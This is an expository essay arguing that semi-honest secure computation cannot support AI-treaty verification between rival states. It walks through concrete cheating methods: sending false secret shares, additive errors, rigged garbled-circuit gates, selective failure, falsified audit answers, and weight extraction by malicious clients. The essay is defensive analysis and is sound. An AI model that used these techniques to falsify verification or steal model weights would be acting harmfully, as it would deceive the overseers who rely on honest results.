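# Why semi-honest security is not enough for verification between distrustful states

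## The two definitions of security and what each promises

Secure multiparty computation uses cryptography to let several parties compute a joint result from private data without revealing that data to one another. Cryptographers prove each protocol secure against a particular kind of adversary, usually either semi-honest or malicious. A semi-honest adversary (also called "honest-but-curious") follows the protocol exactly but tries to learn secrets from the messages it receives. A malicious adversary may depart from the protocol in any way, such as by sending false messages or stopping early. A protocol can be secure against semi-honest adversaries but offer no protection against malicious ones. This gap matters for proposals to use cryptography to verify AI agreements between rival states, because a state that is breaking the agreement has a strong reason to break the protocol too.

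Suppose a treaty forbids any AI model that can complete more than 50 of 100 dangerous tasks. The inspected state, the prover, has a model but will not share its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. The inspecting state, the verifier, wrote the 100 tasks and keeps them secret, because a prover that knew them could train its model to fail those specific tasks. The verifier wants a reliable score and would probably like to have the weights too. If both states trusted the same official, they could give that official the model and the tasks and receive the score. They trust nobody that much, so they need a protocol to replace the official.

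### Tools for computing on secrets

Multiparty computation (MPC) dates from the early 1980s, when Andrew Yao asked how two millionaires could find out which of them is richer without learning anything else about each other's wealth. In general, each party holds a private input, the parties agree on a function, and the protocol gives them the value of that function and nothing more. In *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation*, Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek (2018) point out that running a machine-learning model fits this form. One party inputs the model, the other inputs the query, and only the second party learns the prediction. This special case is called secure inference. The treaty test amounts to a hundred secure inferences, followed by marking and counting that must stay hidden until the final score.

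Many MPC protocols use secret sharing, which splits a value into random-looking pieces called shares. In a (*t*, *n*) scheme, any *t* of the *n* shares are enough to rebuild the value, while any *t* − 1 reveal nothing about it, even to an opponent with unlimited computing power. Two states would use a scheme with two shares, both needed to rebuild the value.

The treaty score, for example, lies between 0 and 100, so it can be split into shares using arithmetic modulo 101, in which the numbers wrap round to 0 after 100. One share is a uniformly random number *r* from 0 to 100, and the other is the score minus *r*, modulo 101. If the model completes 62 tasks, twelve more than the treaty permits, the prover might hold the share 45 and the verifier 17, which add up to 62.

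Neither state can learn the score from its own share. The verifier's share of 17 would give a score of 0 if the prover's share were 84, a score of 30 if it were 13, and a score of 100 if it were 83. Each possible score fits exactly one value of the prover's share, and all of those values were equally likely when the protocol drew the random number. The probability that the verifier's share is 17 is therefore 1/101 whatever the score, so seeing 17 gives the verifier no reason to change its beliefs about the model. The same is true for the prover, whose share of 45 is equally consistent with a score of 30 (if the verifier's share were 86) or any other score.

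The two states can produce such shares without anyone knowing the total. If they already hold shares of each of the 100 task results (1 for completed, 0 for failed), each state privately adds up its own 100 shares, and the two sums are valid shares of the score. Multiplication is harder and requires the states to exchange messages. Addition and multiplication together can express any computation on finite data, including a run of a neural network.

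Garbled circuits, also Yao's idea, achieve the same goal in a different way. One party writes the function as a circuit of logic gates. For every wire it picks two random keys, one standing for 0 and the other for 1. It then encrypts the four rows of each gate's table so that a pair of input keys decrypts only one row, which contains the output wire's key. The other party works through the circuit, decrypting one row per gate, without knowing which bits its keys stand for. It gets the keys for its own input bits by oblivious transfer, a sub-protocol in which a sender offers two values and a receiver obtains the one it chooses, without the sender learning the choice or the receiver learning the other value.

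Where only one side has a secret, a zero-knowledge proof may be enough. It convinces the verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In an example from Evans and colleagues, Alice knows how to colour the points of a graph with three colours so that no two neighbours match, and she can convince Bob that such a colouring exists without showing him any of it. Lindell (2017), in *How To Simulate It*, a tutorial on how cryptographers write security proofs, lists two properties that any such proof system needs. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement. Soundness means that a cheating prover, whatever strategy it uses, has only a negligible probability of convincing the verifier of a false one. In the standard form, both sides know the statement to be proved. This works for a claim about the model that the two states can write down openly,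 but it is not enough by itself for the treaty test, in which the prover must not see the tasks.

### What a semi-honest proof covers

The semi-honest definition is based on a party's "view" of a run, which consists of its input, the random numbers it drew, and every message it received. The party can learn from the protocol only what it can work out from this view. Lindell therefore calls a protocol secure against semi-honest adversaries if, for each party, there is an efficient algorithm, called a simulator, that takes only that party's input and output and produces a fake view nobody can tell from a real one. If a simulator exists, the party could have produced such a view itself from its input and output, so it learned nothing more from the messages.

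Write *x* for the prover's model, *y* for the verifier's tasks and *f* for the function that the two states want to compute, with *f*ₚ and *f*ᵥ for the parts of the result that go to the prover and to the verifier. When *f* involves no randomness, the privacy condition is that simulators Sₚ and Sᵥ exist such that, for all *x* and *y*,

Sₚ(*x*, *f*ₚ(*x*, *y*)) ≈ viewₚ(*x*, *y*)  and  Sᵥ(*y*, *f*ᵥ(*x*, *y*)) ≈ viewᵥ(*x*, *y*).

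The sign ≈ means that the two sides are computationally indistinguishable, so no efficient algorithm can tell them apart with more than a negligible advantage. An advantage is negligible if, for every polynomial *p*, it is below 1/*p*(*n*) once the security parameter *n* (roughly, the length of the keys) is large enough.

The last step of the treaty test shows how such an argument works. Suppose only the verifier is to learn the score. It holds the share 17, receives the prover's share, 45, and adds them to get 62. Its simulator is given the output, 62, but not the prover's share. The simulator draws a random number *v* between 0 and 100 as the verifier's share and uses 62 − *v*, modulo 101, as the prover's message. In a real run, the verifier's share is also uniformly random, and the prover's message is the number that brings the sum to 62, modulo 101. The real and simulated pairs therefore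 have exactly the same distribution, which proves that the message 45 revealed only the score. The prover receives no message in this step, so its simulator only has to draw one random number.

For functions with random results, Lindell needs a stricter condition. The simulated view and both parties' outputs, taken together, must match those of the real protocol. In his example, two parties pool their data and each should receive an independent random sample. A protocol that gave both the same sample would pass a test of the views alone, because a random sample is easy to simulate, but each party would know what the other had received. An inspection that samples a prover's records at random and is meant to hide the selection from the prover could fail in the same way.

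Besides privacy, a protocol should deliver correctness, which requires that the parties' results equal *f*(*x*, *y*), again except with negligible probability. The semi-honest definition includes this requirement, but a reader who sees the word "correctness" in a theorem may find it too reassuring. The requirement applies only to runs in which everybody, including the adversary, carries out each instruction and uses its true input. As Evans and colleagues observe, the outputs in this definition do not depend on which parties the adversary controls, since those parties still run the protocol honestly. The proof shows that the protocol has no bug. If the prover sends the verifier some number other than 45, the definition guarantees nothing about the result, because a semi-honest party by definition sends 45.

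Lindell gives several examples of tasks that become trivial under the semi-honest assumption, which show how much it leaves out. A zero-knowledge proof needs no cryptography, because the prover "can just say this is correct", and a semi-honest prover tells the truth. To commit to a value, which means fixing it now and revealing it later, a party can simply remember it and announce it later. To toss a fair coin, one party tosses it in private and reports the result. All of these schemes satisfy the semi-honest definition, but a treaty inspector would reject every one. Lindell adds that the definition does not cover even a party whose only deviation is choosing its "random" numbers non-randomly, and that this alone completely breaks some natural protocols.

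Semi-honest security still has uses. Computing a joint function of two secret inputs is hard even when everyone follows the protocol, and Evans and colleagues note that semi-honest protocols often serve as the base for stronger ones. They also suit parties that trust one another to act properly but worry that someone will later break into a partner's storage. Lindell describes a similar case, in which parties essentially trust each other but want to be sure that no record of their input turns up elsewhere.

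### Malicious security: comparison with a trusted official

Once a party may do anything, a simulator that starts from its input and output no longer makes sense, because the party may ignore the input it was supposed to use, leaving the "right" output unclear. Listing every forbidden outcome would be tedious and error-prone, according to Evans and colleagues, because nobody can be sure when the list is complete. Cryptographers instead imagine an ideal world with an official whom both states trust. They call a protocol secure if a cheater in the real world can achieve only what it could also achieve in the ideal one.

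In Lindell's version for two parties, with one of them corrupted, the ideal world works as follows.

1. The honest party sends the official its true input. The cheater sends its own input, or any other input of the same length, or a message that it is quitting.
2. If the cheater quits, the official informs the honest party and everything ends there. Otherwise the official computes the function on the inputs that arrived.
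3. The official gives the cheater its output first.
4. The cheater tells the official to continue or to stop. In the first case the honest party receives its output, and in the second it receives only a notice that the other side has aborted.

So the official lets a cheater choose what to feed into the computation and prevent the other side from getting a result, even after the cheater has seen its own. The cheater can do nothing else, so it cannot see the honest party's input or change the result once the inputs are in.

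The definition then requires, for every efficient real-world adversary A, an efficient ideal-world adversary S such that

REAL(A; *x*, *y*) ≈ IDEAL(S; *x*, *y*),

where each side is a pair: what the honest party outputs, and what the adversary outputs. Both members of the pair matter. The adversary's output can contain everything it learned, so a leak that the official would not have permitted would show up as a difference between the worlds. That gives privacy. The honest party's output would differ if some trick had changed it to a value that the official would never have announced, and that gives correctness, this time in runs where one party cheats. In numbers, designers commonly set the statistical security parameter, which governs attacks that get only one try during a live run, to 40 or 80. At 40 such an attack succeeds with a probability of about one in a trillion.

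In the ideal world, the cheater must commit itself by sending the official a definite input, and correctness means that the honest party's result is right for that input. Lindell explains why it is not enough for the result to be right for some input that the cheater could have used. Such an input may exist and yet be infeasible to find, or be easy to find only for someone who already knows the honest party's secret. The ideal world also guarantees what Lindell calls independence of inputs. In a sealed-bid auction, for example, a cheater cannot make its bid exactly one dollar higher than a rival's bid that it has never seen. In the treaty test, a prover therefore cannot tailor the model it enters to the verifier's hidden tasks, except through what it knew of them beforehand. Neither guarantee ensures that the prover enters the model it really uses, because the official has no information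 about that.

Some security models fall between the two definitions. *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, for example, introduced a model for parties that are willing to cheat but want to avoid being caught.

*A Note on the Relation between the Definitions of Security* (Hazay and Lindell, 2010) points out that protection against malicious parties does not always include protection against semi-honest ones, even though semi-honest parties do less. A small protocol shows why. The prover holds one bit, which is 1 if its model completed a certain task, and the verifier holds another, which is 1 if that task is on its list. The verifier should learn whether both bits are 1. In the protocol, the prover sends its bit and the verifier works out the answer.

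If the verifier's bit is 0, the correct answer is 0 whatever the model did, so the verifier should learn nothing about the model. But it has seen the prover's bit in the clear. The protocol is therefore insecure against semi-honest adversaries, because a semi-honest simulator has only the verifier's 0 and the answer 0 to work from and can only guess the prover's bit. The protocol is still secure against malicious adversaries. In the ideal world, a malicious verifier may send the official a 1 instead of its 0, and the official's answer is then the prover's bit. Since a cheating verifier could learn the bit this way anyway, the protocol reveals nothing extra by the malicious standard.

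Hazay and Lindell repair the mismatch by letting the semi-honest adversary also change its input before following the protocol as usual. Malicious security does imply security in this "augmented" semi-honest model. The distinction is a technicality for most protocols, but it has a practical consequence for a treaty, because a malicious-security proof measures leakage against what a state could learn by entering any input it likes. The function that the two states agree to compute must therefore be acceptable to the prover even when the verifier picks the most revealing tasks it can.

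### Why two states alone are the hardest case

The ideal official lets a cheater stop the output because, in general, no two-party protocol can prevent it. Messages travel one at a time, so one party learns the result first and can decline to send the last message. Evans and colleagues cite 1986 work by Cleve showing that protocols cannot avoid this for all functions. Some functions do permit a fair exchange of results, but Lindell notes that two parties cannot toss even a single coin in a way that prevents both of them from biasing the outcome or breaking off early. The usual guarantee against malicious parties is therefore security with abort, which means that a cheater can keep an honest party from getting a result but cannot make it accept a wrong one.

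An abort must not leak information either. Evans and colleagues stress that the chance of an abort must not depend on the honest party's secret input. If the verifier's software halted only when its list contained a task on, say, nerve agents, a prover could find out whether the list contained such a task by sending a malformed message and watching for a halt.

Security can be stronger with more than two parties. If more than half of the computing parties follow the protocol (an honest majority) and they have a reliable way to broadcast messages, protocols exist in which the cheaters can neither falsify the result nor block it. Such a protocol can tolerate one cheater among three parties but none between two, because a majority of two is two. An honest-majority protocol between a prover and a verifier therefore protects each of them only when the other is honest. Any bilateral scheme meant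 to survive cheating needs a protocol for a dishonest majority, which must stay secure even though half or more of the parties may be corrupt, and it can offer only security with abort.

Adding a third party is an old solution. In what Evans and colleagues describe as the first commercial use of MPC, Danish sugar-beet farmers bid for production contracts with Danisco, the country's only processor of the crop. The farmers did not want Danisco, which had a direct stake in the contracts, to see bids that reflected their costs. Representatives of Danisco, the farmers' association and a research project ran the computation together. The designers chose three parties partly because the setting suggested it and partly because it allowed efficient tools such as secret sharing. Two rival states would have to find a third party that neither could win over. If any two of three shares are enough to rebuild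 a secret, a third party that sides with the prover can help it read the verifier's tasks.

If the states cannot agree on such a party, they have to run the test between themselves. In the treaty test, a protocol that is secure with abort would ensure that the verifier gets either the correct score for the model the prover entered, in this case 62, or no score. A prover that expects to exceed the limit of 50 can still refuse to send its share, and the verifier will then know that the test broke off but not what the model scored. The states have to settle in the treaty what an unfinished test means, because the cryptography cannot determine it.

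## What one departure from the protocol can do

In the last step of the treaty test, the prover should send its share of the score, 45. The verifier adds its own share, 17, and gets 62, which is over the limit of 50. If the prover sends 25 instead, the verifier gets 42 and the model passes. The prover has hidden a violation by sending one false number while following every other instruction.

The verifier cannot detect the change. In an honest run, the prover's share is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, so 25 is as likely as 45, and 42 is a possible score. To do so, the verifier would need to know the prover's real share or the true score, and its only source for either is the prover's message.

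The prover does not know the true score either, since its share of 45 reveals nothing about the score. It can still cheat, because subtracting 20 from its share subtracts 20 from the total, whatever the total is. *SMT-Boosted Security Types and Correctness for Low-Level MPC* (2026) describes this property of additive shares, which the two states also relied on to count the completed tasks.

The prover needs only a rough idea of the model's ability to choose the size of the change. If it subtracts 20, every true score from 20 to 70 passes. A true score of 75 would still fail, at 55, and a true score of 15 would wrap round to 96, making a harmless model look like a serious violation. A prover that knew nothing about the model's ability could send a random number and would pass in 51 cases out of 101. A state that built the model and has tried it on similar tasks should do much better.

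### Errors added to hidden numbers

A cheater can also interfere in the middle of a computation by falsifying one of the messages needed to multiply two shared values, which changes the product. Jagielski, Rachuri and colleagues (2025), in *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC*, call this an additive attack. The protocol should produce shares of *x* · *y*, but it produces shares of *x* · *y* + ε instead. The cheater chooses the error ε but cannot see *x* or *y*. According to Jagielski and colleagues, nearly all semi-honest protocols are vulnerable to such errors.

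In several semi-honest protocols, a cheater who breaks the rules can achieve only what it could have achieved by blindly adding a number of its choice to each wire of the circuit, as *Efficient Multi-Party Computation* (Genkin, Ishai and Polychroniadou, 2015) explains. *Circuits Resilient to Additive Attacks with Applications to Secure Computation* (Genkin, Ishai and colleagues, 2014) studies how to protect a computation against such additive errors. This limit on cheaters does not extend to protocols that save work by packing several values into one set of shares. In those protocols, the error can also depend on the hidden values, so the cheater can do more.

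A cheater can sometimes control the outcome just by adding numbers blindly. Jagielski and colleagues point out that a comparison of two hidden numbers ends in a single bit, which a cheater can flip by adding an error in the last step. Suppose the two states decide that the verifier should learn only whether the score is above 50, so that the test reveals less about the model. This makes cheating easier, because the prover no longer has to estimate how far to shift the score. If it expects to fail, it can flip the bit. If it is unsure, and the arithmetic has a wider range than 0 to 100, it can subtract a very large number from the score before the comparison, which makes the answer "not above 50" for any model.

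Jagielski and colleagues used these tricks against joint training, in which several parties train a model on their pooled data while keeping it secret. Their attacks could make the trained model misbehave in ways the attacker chose, or reconstruct exact examples from the other parties' data, with what they describe as essentially zero risk of detection. They simulated the errors on unencrypted data instead of running a full MPC protocol. The errors change the numbers in the same way in both cases, so the simulations are reasonable evidence of the damage, but they don't account for practical obstacles in a live system.

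### A circuit for the wrong function

A party that writes a garbled circuit has even more freedom. The evaluator sees encrypted tables and random-looking keys, and cannot tell from them which function the circuit computes. *Reuse It Or Lose It* (2015) notes that a malicious writer is limited only by the external structure the evaluator expects.

Suppose the prover writes the circuit for the treaty test. The states agreed that the last gate would output 1 if the model's score is above 50, but the prover puts the key for 0 in all four rows of that gate's table, so every model passes. The verifier decrypts one row, as the protocol requires, and gets a valid key that translates to "within the limit". It never sees the other three rows, so it cannot discover that they contain the same key.

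A dishonest writer can attack privacy in the same way. *Reuse It Or Lose It* describes a circuit with altered tables that outputs the evaluator's input. In the treaty test, that input would be the secret list of tasks, and the prover would learn it if the protocol sent the circuit's output back to the prover.

The same paper describes a slower method, called selective failure, that uses the keys for the evaluator's input. For one bit of the task list, the prover offers a correct key for 0 and a useless one for 1. Oblivious transfer hides which key the verifier takes, but if the bit is 1, the computation fails and the abort reveals the bit. Each attempt reveals at most one bit.

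### How a dishonest client extracted model weights

A verifier that wants the model's weights has its own reason to cheat. The best-known demonstration comes from commercial secure inference, where a company's server corresponds to the prover and its client to the verifier.

*Muse* (Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) shows how a malicious client can attack many of the leading semi-honest protocols for secure inference, then presents a protocol that resists such clients. The client learned the model's weights with 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best "black-box" extraction attack, which works out the weights from an ordinary prediction service's answers. *Muse* also reports that the attack scales to much deeper networks. In the comparison of extraction methods in *SEEK* (Chen and Fan, 2022), the *Muse* attack reached networks ten layers deep, while the best earlier method that solved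 directly for the weights reached four.

The attack worked because nothing checked that the client's messages were well formed. In these protocols, the two parties pass the network's intermediate values back and forth as shares. A client that alters its share before returning it alters the hidden value, just as the prover did by sending 25. An ordinary customer can change only the network's input, but this client could interfere at every layer and study the effect on the answers. The server could not see the tampering because, as Chen and Fan explain, the encryption that hides the client's data from the server hides the tampering too.

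So the semi-honest protocol exposed the model more than an unprotected service would have. Chen and Fan add that it allows a more exact copy. In an ordinary service, several different sets of weights give identical answers (reordering the neurons in a layer, for example, changes nothing that a customer can observe), so an attacker can at best obtain a model that behaves the same. An attacker who interferes with the protocol's intermediate values can recover the actual weights.

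The attack in *Muse* needed the model's raw score for every class. Chen and Fan extended it to services that return only the winning class. On ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, their method needed fewer than 50 queries per weight on average, with an average error below 0.03%. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so at 50 queries each, a full copy would still take more than 500 million queries.

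The treaty test would be harder to attack, at least under a protocol whose only weakness is additive errors. A cheating verifier would then learn only the output of the altered computation. That output is a single score from 0 to 100, which carries less than seven bits of information, so each test reveals very little about the hundred task results behind the score. The danger grows if the verifier can repeat the test many times or receives detailed outputs, and it is much greater if the protocol has other weaknesses.

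Later papers mostly extend the finding to other settings instead of repeating the experiment. In *CRISP*, Fang, Zheng and Gu (2026) cite the *Muse* attack as motivation and examine SIMC, a later protocol designed to stop it. SIMC checks the client's messages, but Fang and colleagues argue that it can still leak a layer's inputs and outputs if a programmer combines it with certain techniques for reusing garbled circuits. With enough input-output pairs, finding the weights is a standard regression problem. In their test on one layer of a seven-layer network, the mean squared error of the recovered weights stayed below 0.0001. They do not claim to have broken SIMC's security proof, which covers the basic protocol without these techniques. But an inspector would rely on the software as built, including any shortcuts added for speed.

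There is less evidence about language models. *MPC-Minimized Secure LLM Inference* (2024) describes a system in which the client submits an intermediate state of the model instead of text. It warns that a malicious client could submit a state that matches no possible text and potentially learn weights from the response. The paper proposes a way to block this attack, but no experiment shows how much a client could extract.

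*RobPI* (Xue, Zheng and Lou, 2026) also presents an attack on semi-honest secure inference, but in this one the client does not need to send a malformed message. It makes small changes to an image, such as a face at a security gate, until the model gives the answer the client wants. This took 3 to 8 times fewer queries than earlier attacks. Because the attack depends only on which inputs the client chooses, even a protocol secure against malicious parties would still let the client try this.

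*SONNI* (Sperling and Kulkarni, 2025) considers an arrangement in which a model's owner hires an outside server to run the model on a client's data. The server uses homomorphic encryption to compute on data without decrypting them, and reading the result requires both the owner's key and the client's. If the server is secretly working with the client, it can return the model's encrypted weights in place of the encrypted prediction. The owner cannot read what it is helping to decrypt, so it applies its key as usual, and the client receives the weights. Two states that ran their test in a neutral data centre could face the same problem if the verifier won over the centre's operator.

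In their remedy, the owner hides a small calculation of its own among the client's data. The owner knows the correct answer and withholds its key if the returned result is wrong. For a model with 32,000 weights, they calculate that a dishonest server would have about a 1.5 × 10⁻²⁸ probability of escaping the check.

### Changing the answers in an ordinary audit

A prover can falsify a test without tampering with any cryptography by giving false answers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) studies a regulator that sends questions to a company's model and checks the answers for unfairness. The paper cites Meta as a real case. According to a 2025 Reuters report, the company monitored the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, ran the same searches itself, and deleted the advertisements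 it found.

Their audit compares how often the model gives a favourable answer to each of two groups of people. The company passes if the difference between the two rates, *d*, is no larger than a tolerance ε. A company that would fail can change some answers before sending them. Each change moves one group's rate by 1 divided by the size of the group, so changes in the smaller group have the most effect. If the smaller group has *n*ₘᵢₙ members, the number of changes *m* that the company needs is at least

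*m* ≥ ⌈(|*d*| − ε) · *n*ₘᵢₙ⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. In a balanced audit of 400 queries, each group has 200 members and each change moves the difference by 0.005. Changing two answers therefore hides a disparity of 0.01. If the smaller group makes up only a tenth of the 400, one change is enough.

The regulator can set traps, which Godinot and colleagues call canaries. These are queries to which it already knows the model's real answer, for example because it has put the same question to the company's public service. If the audit has *n* queries and *k* canaries, and *q* is the probability that the company fails to recognise a canary, then

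P(detection) = 1 − (1 − *q* · *m*/*n*)ᵏ.

With *q* at 0.8 and two of 400 answers changed, five canaries catch the company about 2% of the time, and fifty about 18%.

Larger lies are easier to catch. Suppose the verifier could read the model's answers directly in the treaty test. To bring 62 completed tasks down to 50, the prover would have to spoil twelve answers out of 100. By the same formula, five perfectly disguised canaries would catch the prover 47% of the time, and ten would do so 72% of the time. But the verifier would need to know how the model really performs on the canary tasks, and a secret military model has no public service where the verifier could check. Canaries would not help at all in the secret-shared version of the test, because the prover could lower the total by submitting one false share of it instead of spoiling twelve answers.

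Godinot and colleagues propose to hide the audit set among many candidate questions. The company and the regulator first agree on a large set of questions, and the company answers them all and commits to its answers. The regulator then picks a random sample and fetches only those answers by private information retrieval, a technique for reading a database entry without its owner learning which one. The company can no longer target the audited questions, so to cheat it has to falsify answers across the whole set.

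They have a formula for how many changes would then be enough. To pass with probability 1 − δ, a company can make

⌈(|*d*| − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ) / *n*ₘᵢₙ)) · *N*ₘᵢₙ⌉

changes, where *d* is now the difference across all candidates and *N*ₘᵢₙ is the size of the smaller group among them. With 2,000 balanced candidates and a hidden sample of 400, this comes to 220 changes for a 95% chance of hiding the same disparity of 0.01, provided that the tolerance is at least 0.21.

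The jump from 2 to 220 overstates the protection. The theorem proves that 220 changes are sufficient, but a company might need fewer. A company that accepted roughly an even chance of success could stop after ten, which would bring the difference across the 2,000 candidates down to the limit. Ten in 2,000 is the same proportion as two in 400, so canaries would be no more likely to catch the changes than with 400 candidates.

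Godinot and colleagues also calculated the effect for three real datasets, assuming a company wants to hide half of its model's disparity. These are three of their seven cases, each with fifty canaries.

| Dataset and groups compared | Changes needed, ordinary audit | Changes needed, hidden audit | Detection, ordinary audit | Detection, hidden audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-card defaults, by gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
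| COMPAS criminal-justice data, by race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| HateDay social-media posts, by language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Hiding the audit set often nearly doubles the chance of detection, but some of this increase comes from how the comparison was set up. In all seven cases, the tolerance was too tight for a company to reach the safety margin in the formula. The hidden-audit figures therefore count the changes that would remove the disparity completely, while the ordinary-audit figures count those that would remove half of it. The method also achieves little when one group is very small, as the HateDay result shows.

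The treaty test has a further difficulty because the prover sees every candidate question. If the verifier hid its secret tasks among 2,000 candidates, the prover could train its model to fail all 2,000. Godinot and colleagues mention a stronger option, in which the regulator runs private inputs through a model the company has committed to, but they consider it restrictive in practice because of the computing and communication it requires.

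### Which side the cheating harms

A cheating prover mainly corrupts the verifier's result, by sending a false share, writing a false circuit or giving false answers. If it writes the garbled circuit, it may also be able to steal the verifier's tasks. A cheating verifier can steal the prover's secrets, as the client did in the *Muse* attack.

A protocol that protects one party from cheating may not protect the other. The defences in *Muse* and *CRISP* allow the client to be malicious but assume that the server follows the protocol, which Fang and colleagues justify on the grounds that a company has a reputation to lose. *Fusion*, by Dong, Weng and colleagues, addresses the opposite case, in which the server deviates from the protocol or secretly uses a low-quality model. If two states adopted a protocol secure only against malicious clients, the prover's weights would be safe from the verifier,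 but the verifier would still have no assurance that the prover's share was really 45. Each state therefore has to check which party's cheating the security proof covers before relying on a protocol advertised as secure against malicious parties.

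## Why rival states do not fit the semi-honest assumption

Semi-honest security protects a state only while its rival follows the protocol. In the treaty test, whether the rival does so depends largely on what the score would show.

Suppose the prover's model completes 30 of the 100 dangerous tasks, well under the limit of 50. An honest run gives the verifier a score of 30, which is what the prover wants it to see. A false share could only spoil this result, so a state that complies with the treaty has little reason to break the protocol.

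If the model completes 62 tasks, an honest run gives the verifier evidence of a violation. The prover therefore has a reason to cheat, and it can do so by sending a false share, which the verifier cannot detect.

The semi-honest assumption is least plausible when the prover has something to hide, which is the case that makes states want verification. A verifier that relies on a semi-honest protocol has to assume that a state willing to break the treaty will still follow the protocol and supply evidence of its own violation.

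Bayes' rule shows how much depends on this assumption. Let *v* be the probability, in the verifier's view before the test, that the prover is in violation. Let *h* be the probability that a violator follows the protocol anyway. If a compliant state always passes, and a violator that cheats always passes too, then after a pass

P(violation | pass) = *v*(1 − *h*) / (*v*(1 − *h*) + 1 − *v*).

If *v* is 20% and every violator follows the protocol (*h* = 1), a pass reduces the probability of a violation to zero. If half of them do, it falls to about 11%, and if none do, it stays at 20%. A semi-honest protocol does nothing to raise *h*, so the verifier must estimate *h* from other information. With a protocol secure against malicious adversaries, a violator that cheats has perhaps a one-in-a-trillion chance of passing, so a pass is strong evidence about the model the prover entered even if *h*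 is zero.

A compliant state may also have reasons to cheat. In 2014, a panel at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, reviewed a proposal for inspecting warheads. *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015) notes that a host might deliberately fail an occasional test as a threat or to maintain uncertainty. It mentions that Saddam Hussein said he wanted Iraq's neighbours to think he had nuclear weapons.

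The verifier has a reason to steal the weights of any good model, whether or not the prover complies. A compliant prover that trusts a semi-honest protocol could therefore lose its weights.

### Breaking the treaty without breaking the protocol

One objection is that breaking a treaty and breaking a protocol are separate acts with separate risks. A laboratory might build a forbidden model in secret while another part of the government runs the test. Falsifying the test would let more people into the secret and leave more evidence. A government might also explain away a score of 62 by disputing how the verifier marked the tasks, but it would struggle to explain software altered to send false shares.

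So a violator might follow the protocol, and the argument does not prove that *h* is zero. How large *h* is depends on the costs. Let *L* be the cost to the prover of an honest score that reveals the violation, *F* the extra cost if the verifier also discovers a fraud, and *p* the probability of that discovery. Following the protocol costs *L*, while cheating costs *p*(*L* + *F*) on average. Cheating is therefore cheaper whenever

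*p* < *L* / (*L* + *F*).

If fraud doubles the total penalty, cheating is worthwhile when the chance of discovery is below one half. If fraud makes the total penalty ten times as large, the chance has to be below one in ten. Severe penalties can therefore keep a violator honest, but only if the verifier has a real chance of discovering the fraud.

When the prover sends a false share in a semi-honest protocol, the protocol does nothing to raise *p*, the probability of detection. The verifier has to rely on a defector, an intercepted message or a successful search of the prover's machines. These sometimes expose frauds, but a state hiding a forbidden model will already be guarding against them.

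The prover could also refuse to finish the test. If the resulting suspicion would harm it only a fifth as much as exposure, and fraud would double the harm from exposure, the prover does better by cheating than by refusing only when *p* is below one in ten. Treating unfinished tests leniently may therefore reduce the number of false shares, but it gives violators another way to avoid exposure.

Cryptographers call a party that reasons this way and cheats only if detection is unlikely a covert adversary. The objection makes such a violator more believable than one that cheats regardless of risk, but the semi-honest definition excludes both. A violator can also follow every instruction but enter a harmless model in place of the real one, so even a high *h* would not mean that the verifier learns the truth.

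### Do the commercial reasons for trust apply to states?

Companies have better grounds than states for assuming that the other party will behave. One is reputation. Fang and colleagues, following *Muse*, give it as the reason to trust a company's server but not its clients, who come from many different places. A company with thousands of customers could lose most of them over one discovered fraud.

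States also care about their reputations, but this gives a state in violation a reason to falsify the test, because an honest test would certainly damage its reputation and a falsified one would do so only if someone found out. If the two states inspect each other, each also takes a turn as the untrusted client.

Contracts give companies a second reason to behave honestly. A customer that suspects fraud can sue, and a court can order the company to hand over its records. Between states, however, the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if those involved have accepted its jurisdiction. A state that suspects a treaty partner of cheating mostly has to rely on diplomatic pressure, retaliation or withdrawal. It needs evidence to justify any of these, and a falsified test deprives it of that evidence.

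Neither reputation nor a signed agreement stopped the Soviet Union from developing biological weapons. It was one of the three states that took formal custody of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, yet it expanded its weapons programme behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and officials blamed contaminated meat. When British and American specialists visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, their hosts still denied any offensive work. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

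The Soviet Union broke the convention, invented an innocent explanation for the evidence and, as part of the same policy, misled foreign visitors at the sites. The convention had no inspection system, so this case cannot show how the Soviet Union would have behaved in a formal test.

A third reason for trust in commerce is that a company can let outsiders review its code and check that its servers run the approved version. Between rival states, however, the inspected state often controls the machine. In 2012, Glaser, Barak and Goldston warned in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that inspection equipment would most likely stay with the host before use, which could give the host a chance to tamper with it. Even if both states have read all the source code, the verifier still needs to know that the prover's machine is running it.

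The supplier may be dishonest as well. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. In 2020, the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported, drawing on the CIA's internal history, that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged its machines to read customers' messages. The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines. Two rivals that build verification equipment together could face the same problem. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) lists backdoors in jointly developed infrastructure among the risks of cooperation.

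The last commercial reason is that partners who trust each other's conduct may worry only about later leaks. The same can be true within a government. *The Final Security Frontier*, a 2026 paper on satellites by Brandon, Stillman and colleagues, gives the example of NASA and the US Air Force, which work on joint missions under different security rules. Rival states worry about later leaks too, but each also expects the other to try to steal its secrets during the test.

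### Inspectors that spied

Inspecting states have a record of misconduct too. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over a complete nuclear test ban in 1963. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so on-site inspections would provide assurance, but they would also create opportunities for espionage. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. The two states signed only a partial ban that year, which left out underground tests.

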